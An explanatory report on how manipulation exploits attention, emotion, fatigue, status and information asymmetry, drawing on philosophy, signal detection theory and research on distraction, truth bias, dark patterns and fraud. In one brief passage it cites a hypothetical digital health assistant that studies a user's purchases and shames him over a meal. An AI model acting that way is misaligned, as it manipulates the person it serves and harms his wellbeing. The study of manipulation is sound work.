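# How manipulation exploits attention, emotion, fatigue, status and information asymmetry

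## What manipulation is and how a person evaluates a request

Manipulation is influence that works by impairing or misusing a person's judgment. It differs from giving someone good reasons and from removing their options by force or threat. The manipulator may be a person, an organisation or a computer system such as a chatbot, and the target is the person whose decision the influence changes, or would change if it worked. The exact definition is disputed. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right. They discussed it mainly in medical ethics, where many writers hold that it undermines a patient's consent. Psychologists and security researchers approached the subject by studying when people judge requests badly. Manipulators exploit vulnerabilities, which are lasting or momentary conditions that make a person worse at judging a request or less able to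 refuse it. These include scarce attention, strong emotion, fatigue, differences in status, and information asymmetry, where one side knows things that the other does not.

A request is anything that someone asks a person to accept, such as a purchase, a payment, a disclosure, a belief or a permission. For example, a customer is paying for a new phone, and the shop assistant offers insurance for it at £9 a month, with the first month free. To judge the offer, the customer has to notice the terms, including that payments start in the second month unless he cancels. He needs facts, such as what a new screen costs and whether his home insurance already covers the phone. He has to weigh all this against what else he wants the money for. He has to check the source, including whether the assistant earns a commission. Finally, he has to be able to say no with a queue behind him and a friendly person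 waiting for an answer.

A failure at any one of these points is enough to leave a person with a bad deal. One customer might buy an insurance policy they know is poor value because they can't face refusing. Another might be willing to refuse but stay insured because they never noticed the renewal.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

The same setting can show how manipulation differs from rational persuasion and coercion. If the assistant gives the customer a list of repair prices and lets him do the sums, that is rational persuasion, because he can examine the reasons and reject them. If the manager refuses to return the customer's old phone until he signs, that is coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz's distinction between coercion and manipulation. Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation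 leaves them unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Deception is harder to separate from manipulation because the two overlap. A sales assistant who claims that the manufacturer's warranty excludes battery faults, when it covers them, is lying, and most people would say that he is also manipulating the customer. But a person can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a 90-year-old patient who wants it. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 percent do not, and she declines. Both statements are true, so she has no false belief about the odds, but the doctor's choice of wording determined her decision.

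Many nudges use the doctor's method. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately builds into a choice to help people choose better, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Some nudges only make information easier to understand, and few people object to those. Others rely on biases that work outside awareness, and philosophers disagree about which of these are manipulative. Defenders argue that a doctor has to state the odds one way or the other, so deliberately choosing the wording can't be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this argument with the example of a man who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. This doesn't excuse him if he uses the bumping as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview.

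Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that placing manipulation on a line between rational persuasion and coercion gives no test for what belongs in the middle. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but it doesn't look like manipulation either.

### Three accounts and their hard cases

Most attempts at a proper test fall into three rough groups, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

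The natural idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to make precise. If bypassing reason means never touching the target's deliberation, as in the popular (and probably inaccurate) picture of subliminal advertising, then hardly anything counts as manipulation, since even a customer who buys insurance out of guilt has deliberated. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended an influential version of the idea, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers framing and misdirection but leaves out a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the teenager hides neither the method nor the aim.

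A broader reading counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, but this includes too much. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to emotion and may tell smokers nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. One could count appropriate appeals to emotion as rational, but would then have to say which appeals are appropriate, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

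Gorin makes the opposite objection, that some manipulators leave the target's reasoning intact. In his most extreme case, a man stands to inherit from a cousin who believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to go on living without God. The man presents the strongest arguments against God's existence, and the cousin, after a period of reflection, takes his own life. The cousin never reasons badly by his own standards. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate using only good reasons or sound arguments. The word "misusing" in the opening definition has to cover cases like this. Someone who does not share Gorin's intuition could say that the man is wicked but not a manipulator, and it is not clear what would settle the disagreement.

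According to the trickery account, manipulation resembles lying but can induce any faulty state of mind, not only a false belief. The philosopher Robert Noggle gave an early and influential version in 1996. In his view, certain norms or ideals govern beliefs, desires and emotions, and to manipulate someone is to try to make their states of mind fall short of them. A belief falls short when it is false, attention when the person gives too much of it to something that matters less for the choice at hand, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation.

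These standards distinguish three separate faults. The customer at the counter may believe that the policy covers theft when it doesn't. He may understand the terms but think only about the free month. Or he may understand the terms and keep the renewal in mind, but dread a breakage far more than a £150 repair warrants. Correcting one fault doesn't correct the others. The standards also seem to give the right answer about smoking warnings. Smoking is dangerous, so fear is appropriate, and a picture that makes a smoker's fear more proportionate to the danger helps that fear meet the standard for emotion.

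Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether influence is manipulative. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own view of what the target ought to believe and feel, so by his standard a man who spreads a panic he sincerely shares is not manipulating anybody. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the man may well be manipulating people. The choice matters more than it used to because a recommendation algorithm presumably has no view about which emotions are appropriate, so it is hard to see how it could manipulate by itself under Noggle's 1996 standard.

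Nagging is also a problem for the trickery account. The parent who gives in at the tenth request need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. She wants the noise to stop, and giving in will stop it. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, adds the case of a husband, a horrible cook, who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He makes the consequences of refusing too bad for her to accept, without trying to corrupt her beliefs or feelings.

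Pressure accounts take such cases as their model. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because his physician will plainly be upset if he doesn't. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course. He could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but refusing would be awkward, and he wants to stay on good terms with his doctor. The physician's influence is more than persuasion and less than coercion. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also fit this account, but secret misdirection doesn't, because a shop that draws a customer's eye to the free month and away from the renewal clause puts no pressure on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises pure misdirection as an objection to Patricia Greenspan's hybrid view, on which manipulation mixes coercion with deception, but the objection applies equally to a pressure-only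 view. Few writers hold the pressure-only view. Most claim that some manipulation consists of pressure and leave room for other kinds.

The obvious fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and Joel Rudinow did something like this as early as 1978. But that definition doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Noggle's newer proposal, from 2025, is that both work by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty state of mind, and in pressure it is akrasia, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own better judgment. Whether pressure works that way remains open, since the parent who buys the phone may have sensibly judged that a quiet evening was worth buying it.

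Klenk argues that manipulators are all negligent. They choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. This covers the nagging teenager and allows for unintended manipulation. In the 2024 article he recommends a similar criterion, which he calls indifference, for generative AI. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, gives up on strict conditions and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with clear central cases but no sharp boundary.

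The dispute matters much more for writing rules than for studying how decisions go wrong. Klenk's account concerns the manipulator's carelessness, so it doesn't explain what happens to the target. Trickery and pressure both describe harm to the target, and together they cover most of what can go wrong at the phone counter. Trickery distorts the customer's assessment of the offer, while pressure weakens his ability to refuse it. For rules, Klenk's example of a digital health assistant shows why the definition matters. The assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. A regulator who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence may overlook this shaming because the user can see it.

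### When people think a request through

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, that gives a general account of when a person will examine a request. "Elaboration" means thinking about the merits of a message, and a message can change someone's attitude by two routes. *Central and Peripheral Routes* describes the central route as careful consideration of the information that a person feels is central to the true merits of a position. On the peripheral route, the person thinks more superficially and relies on cues, such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that the route depends on the person's motivation and ability.

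Careful thought needs both motivation and ability. A customer who cares a lot about £9 a month but is busy stopping a toddler from pulling down a display has the motivation but lacks the ability. Another customer has an hour to spare and is good with figures, but thinks £9 is too little to bother with. Neither examines the policy. The difference matters for remedies because a warning about what the insurance costs over three years might help the second customer but would do nothing for the first.

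Taking the peripheral route is often sensible, because nobody has time to examine every request and a cue like a shop's good reputation is right more often than not. It becomes dangerous when the person making the request also controls the cue, or times the request for when the target can't look beyond the cue. The central route doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A customer can think carefully and still decide badly if the shop chose which facts to show him.

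The model is a general theory of persuasion, so agreeing through the peripheral route is not by itself a sign of manipulation. This report uses it more narrowly, for its prediction that anything that lowers people's motivation or ability to evaluate a request will make them rely more on surface features and less on what separates a good request from a bad one.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

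The mechanisms of manipulation differ so much that comparing them requires a common measure of their effect on decisions, which signal detection theory provides. Psychologists first used the theory in perception experiments, where a listener had to say whether a faint tone was present, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts.

Suppose the target forms an overall impression of how favourable each request is. Requests worth accepting look better on average than requests worth refusing, but the impressions are noisy and the two ranges overlap, so some bad requests look excellent. The target says yes whenever the impression is better than a threshold. How often the target accepts good and bad requests then depends on how far apart the two kinds look and on where the target has set the threshold.

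Let H be the share of good requests that the target accepts, and F the share of bad ones. Discrimination, which psychologists write as d′ and pronounce "d prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the acceptance threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, 0.50 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes 1.28, and 0.10 becomes −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the target cannot tell good requests from bad ones, and larger values mean that he tells them apart better. The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between the typical good request and the typical bad one. At 0 the target leans neither way. A negative c is a bias towards yes, and a positive c is a bias towards no (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

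Everyday measures of accuracy mix up how well people can tell two things apart with how readily they say yes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test for faces. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones, which makes 84% correct overall. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones, and scores 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they distinguish old faces from new equally well, and the second scores lower because they are readier to say yes.

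Confusing a person's threshold for calling something faulty with their ability to see faults can lead to the wrong remedy. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold. Remedies for a changed threshold would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing the faults.

The measure separates discrimination cleanly from the threshold only if the impressions of good and bad requests follow normal curves with equal spread, and a plain record of yes and no answers is not enough to check this. Using the measure also requires knowing which requests were good. That is fairly easy to determine for fraudulent email but much harder for phone insurance, whose value depends on what the customer wants and how often he drops the phone.

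Researchers have applied the measure most directly to fraudulent email. Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two online experiments in which participants decided either whether an email was phishing or what to do with it. Participants were cautious but still vulnerable, because they had limited ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Those who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat an email as legitimate. More confident participants were better at telling the emails apart but also more willing to treat them as legitimate, so a confident user is not necessarily safe.

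(Readers who go to this literature should check which way round the scoring runs. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, for instance, counts the phishing emails as the signal, so a "yes" there means suspicion. Swapping the roles leaves d′ as it was and reverses the sign of c.)

For phishing, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, found a greater net benefit in interventions that change response bias (the threshold) than in those that raise discrimination. This may not hold for requests in general, because refusing a genuine friend has different consequences from refusing a genuine email. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the phishing task to people whose computers were already part of a long-running field study of security habits. Detection ability was similar to that in the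 earlier online sample, and scores correlated with a questionnaire on security intentions. But the scores were unrelated to what the researchers found on the computers, including malicious software and files. A laboratory d′ measures how well someone judges a set of test items, and it may be a poor guide to how well the same person does on an ordinary working day.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A person receives 100 requests, of which 90 are worth accepting and 10 are not. The table gives the results for the same person in an ordinary state, when distracted, and with a lowered threshold.

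| | H | F | d′ | c | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Distracted | 0.80 | 0.40 | about 1.1 | −0.29 | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Lowered threshold | 0.97 | 0.25 | 2.56 | −0.60 | about 87 | 2 or 3 | about 90 |

Distraction makes the person judge both good and bad requests less accurately. He turns down 9 good requests that he would otherwise have accepted, and accepts 3 more bad ones. (His threshold has also slipped a little, as will often happen in practice, because a real influence need not change only one quantity.) The total he accepts falls from 82 to 76, so anyone who counted only acceptances would think he had become slightly harder to persuade, and would miss the rise in accepted bad requests from 1 to 4.

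With the lowered threshold, the person can still tell good requests from bad as well as at baseline, but is easier to satisfy. Acceptances rise to about 90, and the average number of bad ones rises from 1 to 2.5. This looks like an improvement to whoever makes the requests, because more people say yes and most of the extra acceptances are good.

Compared with baseline, the person accepts 6.3 more good requests and 1.5 more bad ones. He is better off overall if accepting a bad request harms him less than about four times as much as accepting a good one helps him. He is worse off if the good requests are newsletters and the bad ones empty his bank account. d′ and c can't be used to tell these cases apart, because they describe how someone sorts requests and leave out the harm from each kind of error.

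The outcome also depends on the mix of good and bad requests. Suppose the lowered threshold stays the same, but 90 of the 100 requests are now bad and 10 are good. The person accepts about 32, of which 22 or 23 are bad. At the baseline threshold he would have accepted 18, of which 9 were bad. A low threshold that served him tolerably well among mostly honest people does him much more harm once he attracts dishonest ones, even though his judgment has not changed.

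## How distraction, overload and time pressure use up attention

The distracted person in the worked example became worse at telling good requests from bad because he had less attention to give them. Attention is limited, and few people can follow a sales pitch, add up a price and watch a small child at the same time without doing at least one of them badly. Attention is also selective, so people notice only part of what is in front of them. What they notice depends on what they are looking for and on what is large, moving, loud or first on the page. Whoever designs the page or leads the conversation therefore has some control over what the target thinks about.

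A manipulator can use this control to draw attention to a favourable feature, occupy the target's attention so that objections never form, or reduce the time for looking further. Each can lower discrimination, but their effects on the acceptance threshold vary more. Under some conditions, overload makes people refuse more often.

### Drawing attention to a favourable feature

At the phone counter, a large sign about the free first month leaves the customer with less attention for the renewal date. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose every policy has a headline, such as the free month, and a set of terms, such as the price and what the policy covers. Headlines look equally attractive on good and bad policies. The terms of a good policy are better than those of a bad one by two standard deviations on average. The customer gives the terms a weight w in his overall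 impression and the headline the remaining 1 − w. If headline and terms vary independently and by the same amount, his discrimination is

d′ = 2w / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

When the weight on the terms, w, is 0.8, d′ is about 1.9. If the sign reverses the weights, so that the terms count for only 0.2, d′ falls to about 0.5. The customer can then hardly tell a good policy from a bad one, though he may have read every word and believe nothing false.

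The sign probably affects his threshold too. A shop will advertise a feature that looks attractive, so paying more attention to it makes good and bad policies alike look better. If they all gain equally, his answers change just as they would if he had lowered his threshold, and a record of his answers can't show which happened. Drawing attention to a favourable feature therefore tends to lower both his discrimination and his effective threshold. Large signs aren't manipulative in themselves, since drawing attention to the renewal date would raise w and so improve the customer's discrimination.

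### Filling attention so that objections do not form

Psychologists have long known that distracting people can make them easier to persuade. The usual explanation was that distracted listeners can't think up counterarguments. In *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda*, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock (1976) tested a more general idea, that distraction interferes with whatever thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. If so, distraction should make a weak message more persuasive by interfering with objections, and a strong message less persuasive by interfering with favourable thoughts.

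In one experiment, researchers had students listen to a recorded message while noting where an X flashed on a screen, and increased the distraction by making the X appear more often. Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. As the distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one. Afterwards, they also listed fewer objections to the weak message and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong one, which suggests that distraction had interrupted their thinking about the arguments.

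Distraction narrowed the gap in agreement between the two messages, as in the "Distracted" row of the worked example. It had not simply made the students more agreeable. If it had only lowered their threshold, both messages would have gained agreement. The match isn't exact, because the students rated their agreement on scales, so there are no acceptance rates from which to calculate d′ or c. A "strong" argument here also means one that people think well of when they pay attention to it, which is not quite the same as a good argument.

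Distraction is therefore most useful to the people whose requests most need checking, because it helps a seller with a poor case. A seller with a good case loses by distracting customers, who then miss the merits of the offer.

Confusion may take up attention the way a competing task does. In several experiments, sellers who began with something briefly confusing before making their request sold more Christmas cards and note cards than sellers who just made the request. Researchers have suggested that the confusion keeps buyers from forming counterarguments. They may be right, but we can't tell from sales figures whether buyers became worse at judging the offer or just more willing to buy.

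### Believing false statements under load

A target who has no attention to spare for checking a claim might also end up believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, drawing on Spinoza, proposed that understanding a statement includes believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. On the rival account, which they took from Descartes, a person can understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it. If the Spinozan account is right, interrupting people before they can reject a statement should leave them believing it.

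In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Krull and Malone showed people statements labeled true or false and interrupted them on some trials. The interruptions made people more likely to remember false statements as true. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested the idea on more consequential judgments in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half the participants also had to search for digits on the screen while the false statements appeared. The false statements had more influence on the prison sentences these participants gave, and they remembered more of the false statements as true. In another experiment, participants judged how likeable a college student was, with time pressure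 replacing the digit search, and the result was similar.

These experiments used colour to mark the false statements, so participants did not have to identify them. In ordinary life, people have to notice that something is wrong before they can reject it, so one might expect distraction to do even more harm.

Later replications have given the theory less support. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) had 74 Belgian students listen to similar crime reports. One speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew which was which. Half of them also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. In both groups, students judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse. The gap was about as large among those who only listened (0.57 standard deviations) as among those who also counted (0.48).

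A second experiment, with 43 students, followed the original more closely by showing coloured text on a screen. False statements again influenced students both without the extra task (by 1.00 standard deviations) and with it (by 1.35), and the difference was not statistically reliable. The extra tasks did harm memory. In the listening experiment, students who were counting more often mistook true statements for false and false ones for true, and more often forgot that they had heard a statement at all. Load therefore lowered their discrimination, or ability to tell true statements from false ones, but they leaned towards believing statements even without it.

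These null results don't rule out a smaller effect of load. Pantazi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect on prison sentences as large as the one found in 1993, which was very large. In the second experiment, the distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so it is unclear how much attention they gave to that task. The finding that people believe labelled falsehoods even when they can concentrate is better supported and arguably more worrying.

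Other researchers have questioned whether the original pattern shows automatic belief. On the Spinozan account, the mind marks only false statements, so load should impair only people's memory that a statement was false. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, found that load also impaired people's memory that a statement was true.

Guessing is another possible explanation. As an invented example, suppose that people who can't recall a label guess "true" 60% of the time. If they remember the labels of 80 out of 100 false statements and 80 out of 100 true ones, they will call 12 of the false statements true and 8 of the true ones false. If load cuts the number remembered to 60 of each, the errors rise to 24 and 16. The excess of false statements called true has doubled from 4 to 8, even though nobody believed anything automatically or became more inclined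 to guess "true". Studies that separate memory from guessing have tended to favour the Cartesian account.

The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* draws a less worrying conclusion from this research, that people store whichever label, true or false, is useful. Someone learning a language gains little from remembering that a translation was wrong, but someone preparing for a quiz wants to know which answers are right and which are wrong.

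The Spinozan account still has defenders. The philosophical paper *Belief* points out that people who take in information under load go on to use it as a premise in further reasoning, as one would expect if they believed it. Using a claim this way is also what makes it harmful, so it may not matter much to the target whether the belief was automatic. Even so, the claim that nobody can understand a statement without believing it looks too strong. It seems much safer to say that people usually lean towards accepting what they hear, and that load makes them make more errors in both directions.

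### When overload leads people to refuse

If people lean towards belief by default, overload should make them accept more. Hugo Mercier's work predicts the opposite. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Mercier and colleagues argued that people must have ways of checking what others tell them, because communication would otherwise leave listeners open to constant exploitation. Mercier later developed this into a case against the idea that humans are gullible. In his view, the ability to weigh arguments and sources mainly lets people accept claims they would otherwise reject. Without it, they fall back on what they already believe and reject whatever doesn't fit.

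On this view, an overloaded person gets worse at telling good claims from bad ones but also becomes less willing to accept any claim, so a manipulator who overwhelms people may persuade fewer of them. The 1976 result only partly fits, because distraction made students harder to persuade with strong arguments but easier to persuade with weak ones.

The plausibility of the claim seems to explain much of the disagreement. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated one of Gilbert's 1990 experiments in a preregistered study, with a plan set before data collection, and added statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for the implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. This is evidence against the view that people begin by believing everything, but vigilance is still limited because people may accept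 a plausible falsehood.

Most claims that a manipulator needs the target to believe are plausible. People do drop phones, and banks do send messages about accounts. A distracted person will probably not question such claims, for the same reason that he does not question true ones. Distraction is less useful for a strange claim, such as one about an inheritance from an unknown relative, and the manipulator may have to build trust first.

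The form of the message matters as well. Pantazi and colleagues found a weaker truth bias when people read separate statements in a list than when the same kind of material formed a story. A story is harder to check one sentence at a time. (Answers dense with claims raise a related difficulty.)

False statements can also have less influence when the target has something to lose. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles’ heel of the truth bias?*, gave the crime reports to 72 volunteers and promised half of them an extra €5 per report for proposing a fair prison term. In the group without the bonus, false statements moved judgments by 0.74 points, on scales that mostly ran from 0 to 7. In the bonus group they had practically no effect (−0.02 points). The memory results were less clear, because the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

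Pantazi and colleagues conclude that believing is a strong default and that vigilance takes effort, so people become vigilant only when the situation seems to call for it. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. It also suggests why a manipulator would want a request to look minor. A target who takes a phone call for a routine security check has no reason to become vigilant until he knows that thousands of pounds may depend on it.

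### Cutting the time to look further

Thinking carefully about the information at hand may not be enough if the decisive fact is somewhere else. The customer at the phone counter could find out in ten minutes that his home insurance already covers the phone. If he has only five minutes to decide, he doesn't have time to find this out, so he is less able to tell a useful policy from a useless one, however hard he concentrates.

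Someone who is unsure about an offer would normally put off the decision and lose little by waiting. A deadline removes that option, because letting the offer expire amounts to refusing it. A cautious person may still walk away, but sellers usually combine the deadline with a claim that makes the offer look more valuable. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias behind this, which is that people tend to place more value on things they believe are scarce. Its example is a hotel booking site that makes a city look nearly full when plenty of rooms are free. A false claim of scarcity raises the apparent value of good and bad rooms alike, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for accepting one. In frauds, the urgency often comes with fear, which also affects judgment.

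People need to know about real deadlines and shortages. If a train has only two seats left, telling the customer improves his decision even if it also hurries him. A false warning takes away his time to check and gives him a bad reason for not checking. He usually can't tell whether a warning is true, because a countdown to a real deadline looks the same as one that restarts when he reloads the page.

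Hundreds of shopping sites were already using these designs by 2019. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues ran an automated crawler over about 11,000 shopping sites and counted 393 countdown timers on 361 sites (roughly 3%) and 632 low-stock messages on 581 sites (roughly 5%). Some of these timers and messages may have been accurate, but the crawler looked for text, so it will have missed designs that relied on images or layout.

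Those counts are now seven years old and are weak evidence of how common the designs are today. Ruohonen and colleagues still describe dark patterns as extremely common in online marketplaces, but they analyse imagined scenarios and provide no new count. Counts also don't measure how many purchases the timers change. Measuring that would require an experiment that shows similar customers the same offer with and without a timer, and a way to tell afterwards whether the extra purchases were good ones.

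### Pauses and payment warnings

If distraction works by preventing thought, time to think should undo its effects, and some direct evidence shows that it does. In an experiment similar to the 1976 one, distraction again reduced the influence of argument strength, and distracted people relied more on their feelings at the time. When people had more time to think about the message, distraction no longer reduced that influence, and they relied less on their feelings.

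Such a pause restores the target's ability to tell good offers from bad ones, so it should do an honest seller little harm. But it only helps with information that the person already has or can get. A customer who never saw the renewal date will not work it out by thinking harder, but might find it by spending an evening at home with the policy. The pause should also take the target away from the source of the pressure, since thinking for ten minutes while the caller keeps talking is not really a pause.

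Telling people to be careful seems to do less than offering a bonus. Pantazi and colleagues note that in earlier research, neither making people accountable for their judgments nor years of experience as a professional judge reduced the truth bias. The bonus did reduce it. In their second experiment, conducted online with 284 participants, high stakes reduced the influence of false information when people knew about the stakes while taking the information in, but not when the stakes were raised afterwards.

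This result suggests a problem with the warnings that banks show before a transfer. By the time the target reaches the payment screen, he has already heard the story and may have believed it for weeks. If the result carries over from crime reports to payments, which would need testing, a general reminder that his money is at risk will come too late to change what he believes. A warning might work better if it came before he accepted the story. A late warning might still work if it gave him a new fact, such as that the name on the account doesn't match the name he entered.

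A late warning could also help without changing his beliefs, by raising his threshold for paying. Someone who still thinks the caller is probably from the bank may decide to ring the bank before paying. Canfield and Fischhoff found that moving the threshold brought more benefit with phishing emails, and the same may hold for payments.

When most payments are genuine, a warning can hold up many more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a warning stops half of those and 2% of the rest. It then prevents 5 frauds and holds up about 200 genuine payments. That may well be worthwhile if the 200 people lose an hour and the 5 would have lost their savings. It is less worthwhile if the same warning appears on every payment, because people may learn to click past it. A bank that can pick out the riskier payments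 and warn only about those holds up fewer genuine ones and gives its customers more reason to read the warning.

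## How emotion changes what a request seems worth

Fear, excitement or shame can make a person judge a request badly even when he has plenty of time and no distractions. Suppose a caller tells a woman that her son has caused a road accident and needs £2,000 for a lawyer within the hour. Her fear fixes her attention on getting him out of trouble, so she may not notice that the caller never used his name. It also makes £2,000 seem a small amount to pay, though it seemed a lot earlier that day. Hanging up would be painful too, because she would wonder whether she had abandoned him.

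When fear narrows a person's attention, she gets worse at telling a real emergency from a false one. She will also accept a weaker case than usual if emotion makes money matter less to her or makes refusing painful. She might even suspect a fraud and pay anyway, because she can't bear the small chance that the story is true.

### Visceral influences

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, grouped emotions with hunger, pain, sexual desire and drug cravings as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and change how much a person wants other things. Pain makes painkillers more attractive, for example, and anger does the same for aggression.

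As a visceral factor gets stronger, the person focuses on whatever would relieve it and loses interest in other things. He also becomes more short-sighted, but only about things connected with the feeling. A hungry man will accept a bad deal to eat now instead of later, but he is probably no more impatient than usual about money he can't spend on food. Loewenstein adds that strong feelings make people more selfish. That doesn't fit every case of manipulation, since the woman on the phone is thinking about her son.

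Mild feelings do little harm. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early, but someone who is extremely sleepy may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. According to Loewenstein, the classic cases of impulsive behaviour fall between these extremes, when people still know what they should do but struggle to do it.

He also put the idea mathematically. Let v be the value a person's behaviour implies he places on something, v_d the value he thinks it is in his interest to place on it, and a the strength of the feeling. The gap v − v_d grows with a while he has the feeling, but almost disappears when he only expects to have it later. In the evening a man can calmly decide to get up at six and put the alarm clock across the room, but at six he wants ten more minutes far more than he thinks he should.

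Because a mistake here means acting against the person's own view of his interests, he can know he is making one at the time. This is close to the akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, that Noggle sees in pressure. It may also explain why so many sellers and fraudsters insist on an immediate answer. Loewenstein guesses that they know the feeling will fade.

He called his claims "propositions" to mark them as tentative. Much of his evidence comes from addiction, torture and severe pain, which may be a poor guide to milder states, such as a customer's excitement about a phone.

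### The hot-cold empathy gap

People tend to mispredict what they will do when aroused ("hot") if they are calm ("cold") at the time, and what they will want once calm if they are aroused. Psychologists now call this the hot-cold empathy gap. In 1996 Loewenstein wrote of an "empathic gulf".

In a 1984 study, researchers asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most wanted to avoid it. None changed her mind before labour, but most did once it began, including women who had given birth before. The women had evidently misjudged how the pain would affect them, but the calm choice wasn't necessarily the right one, because someone in pain knows something about it that she didn't know a month earlier.

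In another study, people learned that most participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had given what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Most still thought they themselves would have refused. A person who hears about a telephone fraud and thinks "I'd never fall for that" may be making the same error. He is predicting while calm how he would behave in a panic, and he will see little point in precautions such as agreeing with his family always to ring back.

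People who are hungry, ill or excited often fail to predict how they will feel once that state passes. Hungry shoppers buy too many groceries, and sick people cancel appointments for later in the week, by which time they have recovered. Loewenstein thinks this effect is smaller than the reverse, in which calm people fail to predict how they will feel in such a state. It still matters for large decisions, such as signing a two-year contract in the excitement of a sales event.

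Memory doesn't correct these errors very well. In a study of remembered pain, 59% of participants could recall some aspect of the sensation and the rest could recall none of it. Nobody felt the pain again in the way people can replay a tune in their heads. Loewenstein suggests that past behaviour therefore becomes harder to understand as the feeling behind it fades. He cites an interviewer who spoke to victims of Stalin's terror who had betrayed friends after being kept awake or made to stand for hours. The interviewer observed that many were haunted years later because the methods seemed so mild in retrospect. Victims of fraud may blame themselves for a similar reason, and their relatives, who never felt the panic, may find it even harder to understand why they paid.

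### Excitement, frustration and misleading advertisements

Much of the literature on emotion and fraud is theoretical, so Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (2018). In it, 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 played a rigged reaction game for money. In the exciting version, players first lost a fairly large sum and then gradually won money, to sounds such as clapping. In the frustrating version, they won first and then gradually lost, to sounds such as booing. The calm version had small stakes and no sounds. After each of eight rounds, players spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had classed as misleading. They then rated how much they believed one of its claims and how likely they would be to buy the product if it were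 available locally and cost didn't matter.

Excited and frustrated players both reported a greater intention to buy than calm players did, but the groups did not reliably differ in how far they believed the claims. Arousal seems to have made people want the products more without making them more gullible, which looks like a lowered threshold for buying. The experiment can't confirm this, because it included no honest advertisements to compare with the misleading ones.

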